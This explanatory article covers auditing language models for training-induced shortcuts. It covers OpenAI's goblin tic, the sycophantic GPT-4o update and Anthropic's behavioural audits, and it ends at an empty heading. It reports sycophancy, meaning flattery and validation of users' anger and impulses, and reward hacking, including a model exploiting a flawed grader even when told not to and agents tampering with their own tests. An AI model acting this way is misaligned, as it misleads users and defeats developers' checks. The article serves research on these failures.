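# Auditing trained language models for surface-level shortcuts before they compound

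## What surface-level shortcuts are and how training produces them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models can develop writing habits, such as opening with praise whatever the question or breaking a two-sentence reply into bullet points. Often a model learns a habit that nobody asked for, because the feature happened to be common in the examples it imitated or in answers that scored well. A surface-level shortcut is a visible feature of responses (a word, phrase, layout, length or tone) that a model picked up in this way and that the task does not need. Auditing for shortcuts means looking for such features and tracing them to their source, preferably before further training builds on them.

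### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a string of calendar entries.

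In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses to prompts, still by next-token prediction. People used to write these responses, but models now write most of them because, as Lambert explains, a strong model's answers are better than most people can write at scale. SFT trains the model to copy incidental features of the examples along with the features that made them good. If a quarter of the examples end with an offer of further help, the model will tend to end about a quarter of its responses that way.

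Developers then collect preference data. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, both responses explain in a sentence why the sky is blue, and the preferred one mentions Rayleigh scattering while the other relies on the phrase "basically just physics". The annotator may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and model-made data as consistent but high in bias, so that a judge's quirks appear systematically throughout the dataset.

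These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the data, under the assumption that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.

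Finally, in reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses, and the responses it generates are called rollouts. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point by penalizing drift.

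Real pipelines add more stages and use several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities the company's reward signals are meant to capture. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly. In the standard recipe, though, the score applies to the whole response and doesn't show which sentence was responsible for it.

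### How an accompanying feature earns reward

In a hypothetical example, a company collects 1,000 pairwise comparisons of answers to home repair questions. In 400 of the pairs, exactly one answer contains the phrase "in a nutshell". No annotator cared about the phrase, but it appears in the winning answer in 260 of those 400 pairs (65%) because most of the careful answers came from an older model that used it a lot.

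A reward model that could see only whether the phrase was present would learn to add about 0.62 points for it, since $\sigma(0.62)$ is 0.65. A real reward model also sees the rest of the answer, and if it could recognise careful advice perfectly, it would add nothing for the phrase. But detecting three words is much easier than judging plumbing advice, so the model might still add, say, 0.2 points for the phrase.

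The policy now writes eight answers to a question about a dripping tap. All eight are equally useful, but the two that contain "in a nutshell" score 0.2 higher. The update makes those two answers more likely, including the phrase, and a few rounds later four answers out of eight contain it. Diagnosing taps better would raise the score more, but the policy learns that slowly. The phrase may also add 0.2 points on prompts that the comparisons never covered, such as a request for the date of a treaty.

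The 65% is realistic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, an open dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature at a time while keeping the rest roughly the same. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the average correlation between the feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model trained on this data and −0.12 for people.

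The human figure comes from only 100 comparisons per feature, but the degree of imbalance in the data was a poor predictor of how far the reward models diverged from human preferences. The models matched those preferences most closely on lists, where the data was most imbalanced, and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon, where the data was almost balanced.

### Tics, conventions and sycophancy

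A verbal tic is a shortcut in wording, an expression that recurs with little connection to what the response needs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, where they review the research and user complaints. Establishing a tic takes repetition across comparable prompts or through a long conversation. Even repetition is weak evidence alone, because a manual has to repeat its technical terms and reassurance suits someone who has just described an illness.

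Wu and colleagues ask about the context of each pattern. For a stock opening, they ask whether it helps the reader or appears regardless of the task's length and content. For a favourite word, they ask whether it is more common than in comparable writing in the same genre, and whether it draws a distinction the passage needs.

The same caution applies to layout. Lambert's *Lecture 9* compares answers from open models before and after preference training. The earlier answers tend to be a single unbroken block of prose, while the later ones keep the same facts but put the definition first and add headers and numbered lists, which makes them easier to use. Headers are a normal convention in a page-long explanation, but a model that puts one over a two-sentence reply is probably using a shortcut.

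Sycophancy overlaps with tics but needs different evidence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Many researchers now also include excessive praise and unearned moral approval. Counting phrases can show how often a model writes "great question", but Wu and colleagues point out that an auditor has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted to establish sycophancy.

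Sycophancy may have no telltale phrase to count. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as one form, where the response leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. Another form is reversing a correct answer after the user pushes back without a new argument.

Praise is hard to classify because it can be a tic, sycophancy or both. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates it from agreement, since a model can tell users that they are wrong and still flatter them. Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Congratulating a child on solving 5+5 is fine, but the same praise would be excessive for a mathematics professor. The paper's measure estimates how much praise the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, and counts only the praise beyond that. Against human labels, it scored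 0.919 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an LLM judge scored 0.700. But the labels came from two of the paper's authors, and two veteran schoolteachers who repeated the exercise agreed with them only moderately, so what counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste.

### Cows, grass and long answers

Researchers found shortcuts in classifiers, networks that sort images or texts into categories, before anyone worried about them in chatbots' prose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under changed conditions. One network recognised cows on grass but missed cows on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from familiar hospitals but did poorly on those from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the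 scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at choosing the right line of argument by detecting the word "not".

Tests on data from the same source as the training data didn't reveal any of this, because the cue worked there too. Audits of language models can miss shortcuts in the same way. The audit distribution, the set of prompts and responses on which a check runs, can differ from what the trained policy later produces, and a shortcut may show up only where the two differ.

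A reward model can take the same kind of shortcut, scoring answers by a visible feature that often accompanies good ones. The policy then learns to produce that feature. Length became the classic example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models with reinforcement learning on three sets of preference data. On one set, made up of general questions that called for long answers, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers then compared responses of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, the rise in reward was 2% of the overall rise on the general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions.

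Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On the general questions, language models standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. A simple preference for long answers does not seem to explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens on average, against 118) but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty had steered the policy away from padding and towards fuller description.

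The evidence against the reward model itself is stronger. Balancing the general-question data by length eliminated the correlation between score and length and lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the model seems to have learned little besides length.

### Where an audit can look

Evidence of a shortcut can appear in training data, reward signals, rollouts and the responses users receive. Checking each one requires a different kind of access.

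Auditors can check the training data by counting how often a feature appears in the SFT examples, or by comparing its frequency in preferred and rejected responses. This requires access to the datasets, which large companies mostly keep private. Bharadwaj and colleagues were able to do their work from a university because of open collections such as Skywork. An uneven count shows that the model could have learned a shortcut, but not whether it did.

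An auditor can probe a reward signal with pairs of responses that differ in a single feature. This requires running the reward model or LLM judge on text the auditor chooses. Anyone can do this with open reward models, but outsiders can't run a company's internal ones.

Rollouts show whether the policy is taking up the feature early enough for the developer to intervene, but this check requires the developer to have saved them along with their scores. Outsiders usually lack access to rollouts and can at best compare published checkpoints from successive training stages, as Lambert's *Lecture 9* does.

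Responses from deployed models are the most accessible evidence, but developers can see more of it than outsiders. A developer can search real traffic and knows which settings each user had chosen. Outsiders can send prompts and collect other people's complaints, but they may not know which model they are testing. Wu and colleagues note, for example, that Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services in September 2026 without changing the name. Only a developer can realistically investigate all four places, as OpenAI did when it traced its models' odd overuse of the word "goblin" in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

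Access to a model doesn't help an auditor who tests the wrong things. An audit's result can depend on its coverage, which is the set of features, prompts, settings and training stages it examines. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its responses on chemistry, so an auditor who tested only chemistry would have cleared the model.

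### How shortcuts compound

A shortcut compounds when it grows because the outputs of one training stage or model become data or reward for the next. This can happen within a single reinforcement learning run, where each update trains on the latest round of rollouts. If a phrase slightly raises the reward, training makes it more likely, so it appears in more rollouts and is reinforced again.

The training charts may look excellent while this happens. Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As policies trained against the smaller models, their scores from those models kept rising, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. A stronger KL penalty slows the drift but also prevents some of the useful learning the reward would have produced.

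Training on a model's outputs can pass its shortcuts to the next model. In rejection sampling, a common method, developers generate many responses per prompt, keep those that the reward model scores highest and use them for fine-tuning. Features that the reward model scores too highly are then over-represented in the examples, and the next model can learn them by imitation, even if developers have since fixed the reward.

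Distillation, or training on another model's answers, has a similar effect. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that student models reproduced the characteristic sentence patterns of their own teacher more than those of other candidate teachers, and that teacher-associated patterns still recurred after the researchers removed formatting markers. Lambert argues that human data, varied teachers, the removal of duplicates and strong quality filters largely prevent the general decay that people fear from training on model output. That may well be right, but it is less reassuring about verbal tics, because a quality filter will let through a good answer that contains a pet phrase.

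The slowest route is through public text. People publish what models write, and developers collect web pages to pretrain new models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) concludes that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and style of newer ones. About four-fifths of the recent growth in AI-written or AI-edited pages comes from poorly connected sites, so how much of this text a new model learns from probably depends on how its developer selects and weights pages. A developer can stop reusing its own rollouts, but it can't remove what is already online. Filtering is also imperfect, because the available detectors rely on the same stylistic patterns that the filter is meant to remove.

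## OpenAI's goblins: a habit that spread over several models

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other small creatures in their metaphors, often where they did not fit the subject. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality and described its investigation in a report of 29 April 2026.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

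The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across the words a few times and asked colleagues to add them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

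OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was right, because the company published the percentage increase but not the starting rate. A 175% rise means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often as before. If the word had started out in one response in a million, almost nobody would have noticed the difference, but if it had started out in one in a thousand, millions of people might have.

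By mid-March 2026 OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4, and staff and users had noticed a much bigger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March, and mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the developer prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's request. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

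The public learned of the problem through that instruction. On 28 April Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, posted its wording. It prohibited talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals and creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Users on X turned "goblin mode" into a meme the same day. Some suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

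### What outsiders could see

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI's report came out, describes how one user tried to reproduce the habit. The user sent short prompts to five GPT models, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced one goblin from GPT-5, one from GPT-5.1 and none from the three later models.

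The author concluded that the goblins probably did not come from training on human feedback, because they should then have shown up in these tests. The author leaned towards another explanation, a weak state that coding personas sometimes trigger. Scott Alexander, a blogger, had guessed that some raters enjoyed goblin imagery and that a quirk of training exaggerated their approval. The author added a line acknowledging that OpenAI's report was closer to Alexander's guess. However, the report attributed the goblins to a personality reward and did not mention raters' tastes.

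The test failed because it used the wrong kind of prompt. The habit consisted of unprompted metaphors in ordinary answers, and a question about creatures or favourite words doesn't call for a metaphor. Ten samples were also too few to catch a word that turns up once in several hundred responses. One commenter, whose standing instructions asked for a wry sense of humour, easily found goblins in GPT-5.5. After the commenter said they liked the jokes, goblins and tiny hats appeared every other turn.

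Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, provided better outside evidence. It used its own traffic to chart the use of words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in successive GPT models, without any instruction suppressing them. The chart confirmed the pattern, but Arena had no way to see which reward caused it.

### Splitting the traffic by personality

A ChatGPT personality works through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI broke down its traffic by personality and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

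To compare the rates, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses. Nerdy had 66.7/2.5, or about 26.7 times its proportionate share. Everything else had 33.3/97.5, or about 0.34 times. The ratio is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78,$$

so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response. If OpenAI counted every occurrence and some responses contained several goblins, 78 is strictly the ratio of mentions per response.

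OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument "reasonable but not enough" because internet culture provides the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible. Web text may explain why a model produces whimsical goblin metaphors at all, but something particular to Nerdy must explain why they were concentrated there.

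That cause may not be training. The prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Traffic from a single period can't separate these effects, but comparing two models helps. OpenAI's chart shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

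That is roughly a 40-fold rise for Nerdy and a 1.6-fold rise for the default. If the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and the rest of the traffic grew about as fast as the default did, the gap in GPT-5.2 was only about threefold. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI did not publish the mix of personalities. But if the Nerdy prompt and its users stayed much the same between the two models, neither can explain most of the gap, so something in training must have changed.

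### Finding the reward

OpenAI already suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. Matching by task matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a tax question, and its answers may score differently for unrelated reasons.

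The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other signals. It tended to score responses with creature words higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a dataset with a difference of a hundredth of a point counts the same as one with a difference of a whole point. In the remaining 23.8%, responses with creature words scored the same or lower.

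OpenAI did not give the number of datasets either. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If positive and negative results were equally likely, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about once in 75 attempts. So the preference is probably real if the datasets were reasonably independent, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was strong.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the tone of the responses that contained it. A response with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain noun, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring both versions, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to change one feature at a time. OpenAI did not report such a test.

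The distinction hardly matters for how the word spreads, because training promotes the whole response, including the goblin. It matters more for the repair, because a reward that favors whimsy in general could promote some other creature once the goblins are gone.

### How the habit reached everyone else

A third of goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, the company tracked mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, with made-up numbers, if the share of Nerdy samples mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of other samples might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08%.

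Leakage would produce curves like these, because the same network generates both sets of samples, and an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under all of them. But another influence that favoured creature words everywhere would also produce parallel curves. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but it would be expensive for a model of this size, and OpenAI described no such run. OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

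The released models also fit this account less neatly than the training curves do. If the habit had carried over in equal proportion, goblin mentions would have risen about 40-fold under the default personality, as they did under Nerdy, but they rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI did not discuss this discrepancy. The training curves may cover only part of what happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and later stages may have reduced the habit in ordinary conversation. After Nerdy, mentions rose most under Quirky and Friendly, and they fell under the two businesslike personalities, which suggests that the habit spread most easily to styles that leave room for jokes.

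In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of leakage under controlled conditions. They built training examples in which every answer contained the word "goblin" and fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a different system prompt for each copy. They then measured how often each copy produced the word under the prompt it was trained with and under the others.

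How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. A Llama copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and an average of 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, the one closest to Nerdy in name, the rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Based on this evidence alone, a goblin habit rewarded under a playful persona should have appeared mostly under that persona.

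The result depended on the model's earlier training. When the researchers first trained a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt and then repeated the training under other personas, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the first round had already raised the rate across prompts. But the second round also raised it about equally across prompts, including those not used in that round. ChatGPT was arguably closer to this two-stage experiment, since OpenAI had measured a rise in goblin mentions across ChatGPT months before GPT-5.4.

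These goblin models learned the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's learned it from a reward. Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, on a more serious habit. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted any answer containing a test function that ran without errors, even an empty one. Before this training, the model never exploited the flaw. After training under a "programmer" prompt, it cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

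So a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, including one that prohibits it. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's goblin problem arose this way, and the Playful Mentor result is a reason to look for a second cause.

### Goblins in the training data

OpenAI found a second route by which the habit spread when it searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Many examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and further searching turned up other creatures. OpenAI also classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

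Commenters on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that older technical writing often used "gremlin" for mysterious faults, so some uses of the word in a coding tool are ordinary jargon. Somebody has to read the examples in context before deciding which creature words to remove.

The search showed that the next model was about to imitate answers with creatures in them. It did not show how many of those answers were earlier models' rollouts, or how much they contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the process as a loop with five steps:

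1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. Developers use model-written rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes readier still to produce the word.

The loop continues because the model from the fifth step writes the rollouts for the next round. The fourth step also takes the word out of its original context. A rollout written under the Nerdy prompt was rewarded for sounding nerdy, but once it becomes an SFT example, the model may learn it simply as a good answer, so the habit can outlast the personality and the reward that started it.

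GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it had no Nerdy setting. It seems to have picked up the habit from inherited examples, but the faulty reward may also have been active during part of its training, which began before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI did not separate the two effects, and the increase alone can't show which was larger.

### Which remedies treated the cause

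OpenAI made four changes that acted at different points. Retiring the Nerdy personality took out of use the prompt that produced the most goblin mentions. Based on the traffic shares, that alone could remove about two-thirds of mentions if Nerdy's users moved to other settings and got goblins at the ordinary rate. But it didn't change the model's weights, so whatever tendency had spread to the other personalities remained.

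OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, which addressed the first two steps of the loop, where the problem began. It also filtered creature words out of the training data, which addressed the fourth step. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5. If the account is right, both were necessary, because data written under the old reward would have kept teaching the habit, and the reward, if left in place, would have kept producing more such data.

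For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on the developer instruction, which only suppresses the symptom. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the instruction a workaround. In PC Gamer, Jeremy Laird compares it to a band-aid and doubts that OpenAI has addressed the root cause. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it".

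That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, but not for OpenAI's whole response, which also included changes to the reward and the data. A better objection is that the report has no results from a model trained after those changes. The drop in GPT-5.4 followed the retirement of a personality, so it doesn't show whether the new reward and filtered data worked. A filter built from a list of words will also miss any creature not on the list.

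Zhao and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require developers to know which word a model will overuse. While a model trains under one system prompt, they use a version of the KL penalty to penalise any change in how it responds under the default prompt. In Qwen3-4B trained to say "goblin" as a helpful assistant, this cut the word's average rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt went from 56.0% to 61.0%. In principle, a company could use the method to keep a nerdy persona's quirks out of its other products. So far, the results on goblins come from two small models that learned by imitation. The method also wouldn't stop a model from picking up creature words later from reused SFT data, unless developers applied the penalty there too.

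### Whether a harmless habit is worth the trouble

One view is that this was too much work to spend on a joke. OpenAI called a single "little goblin" harmless and even charming, and the commenter with the wry assistant enjoyed its jokes. Laird considers it a minor problem for a field full of poorly understood quirks. Wu and colleagues propose measuring three things separately: how often a pattern recurs, whether it suits the context, and whether it distorts what people believe. The goblins recurred often and didn't suit the context, but there is no evidence that they misled anybody, and working on them takes time away from answers that do.

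*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that the goblins deserve serious attention. Its title refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into raw material for them. The essay does not compare the consequences, but argues that the underlying dynamic needs no intelligence or planning. Training rewards a narrow shortcut, which then spreads beyond the setting where it was rewarded. On this view, the goblins were easy to catch because a text search could find the word. The same kind of spread could change how often a model calls a tool, how it frames an ambiguous question or how confident it sounds, and there would be no odd word to search for.

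The essay overstates the evidence in places. It treats the leakage as confirmed, when OpenAI inferred it from parallel curves, and its claim that such leakage is probably much more common than the visible cases is a guess, though a reasonable one. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts the goblins in a longer history of models that score well in ways their developers did not intend. Examples range from a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of racing, to coding agents that tamper with their own tests. The goblins do resemble these cases, but a goblin metaphor is weak evidence that a model will cheat, and nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

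A narrower argument for the effort seems more convincing. Counting a harmless word may help developers find where a reward is affecting behavior outside its training prompt, before something less visible spreads the same way. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, goblins and cheating both spread when the researchers trained them under the helpful-assistant prompt. Cheating spread completely, with Qwen3-4B cheating at a rate of 69.0% under the training prompt and 69.5% elsewhere.

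The check that first pointed to the cause was also easy to run. Splitting mentions by personality requires only the response text and each user's personality setting, not access to rewards or rollouts. In November, OpenAI already knew the word and had measured a rise in its use, so trying the same split then would have taken little effort. It is unknown whether it would have pointed to Nerdy that early, but if it had, GPT-5.5 might have begun training without the goblins.

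## The GPT-4o update and how broad a pre-release check must be

A year before OpenAI traced the goblins, it released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The update had gone through several kinds of review, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### A weekend in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement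 that preceded the full post-mortem of 2 May.

OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes, which it tests separately and then combines into one model for evaluation. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

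A thumbs-down is often a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give it to an answer that is right or to one that just pleases them. Someone who asks whether to quit a job also rates the advice long before learning how the decision turns out. In its first statement, the company blamed the update's overreliance on short-term feedback.

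The post-mortem added that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how two changes can each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer 0.3 points less than a plain one, while each of two new signals gives it 0.5 points more. If developers add one new signal and give it a quarter of the total weight, flattery still loses:

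$$0.75 \times (-0.3) + 0.25 \times 0.5 = -0.10.$$

If they add both, the primary signal keeps only half the weight, and flattery wins:

$$0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = +0.10.$$

OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it called this explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

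### Why each layer of review missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models that mirror the user's emotions, but had not yet made this research part of the release process.

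The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. A model that tells an ordinary user that a bad business plan is brilliant would pass most of these tests. OpenAI reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products. This update probably did not qualify, because OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle".

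OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted them was likely to come out well whether the answers had improved or had only become more flattering. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely without distinguishing between these two explanations.

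Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because its metrics were favourable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

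The problem was foreseeable. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Had OpenAI written a release test for each fault the Model Spec names, it would have tested for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. It later offered this choice, and one of the options was Nerdy, the personality in which mentions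 of goblins became common.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to block the update.

But the rule has no threshold. Testers who spend days with each new model may well feel that something is off about most of them, and OpenAI did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many good updates the rule would delay, or how soon managers under pressure would start to overrule it again.

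The new sycophancy tests are limited in a different way, because they cover a problem OpenAI already knows about. The company acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot changes in tone or style. A sycophancy test could not have caught the goblin problem that appeared half a year later.

### How Anthropic decides what to test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to check a much wider range of behaviour before release. In its automated behavioural audit, one language model (the investigator) puts the model under test into simulated situations, and another (the judge) scores what happens. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit of Claude Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. The model came out on 22 September 2026 and had the best audit scores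 to date, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also runs narrower tests on particular subjects. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) found the model broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 5, in the tests on user wellbeing and bias.

The system card that Anthropic published three weeks earlier for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the method in detail. The audit starts from about 2,100 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. Some involve attempted misuse or give the model an opportunity to misbehave, while others simulate routine use or explore behaviour that might be surprising but not harmful. An investigator model can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. Two investigator models each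 work through the conversation scenarios, for a total of about 4,100 investigations per audited model.

Anthropic picks scenarios because they are revealing or dangerous, not to match how often they occur in practice. It uses real internal sessions sparingly as starting points for investigations, partly because too many could tie the audit to one situation. The list of scenarios keeps growing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method as it stood in spring 2026, reports about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 investigations. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, so here too past failures help determine what the next check covers.

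### What a sycophancy score means

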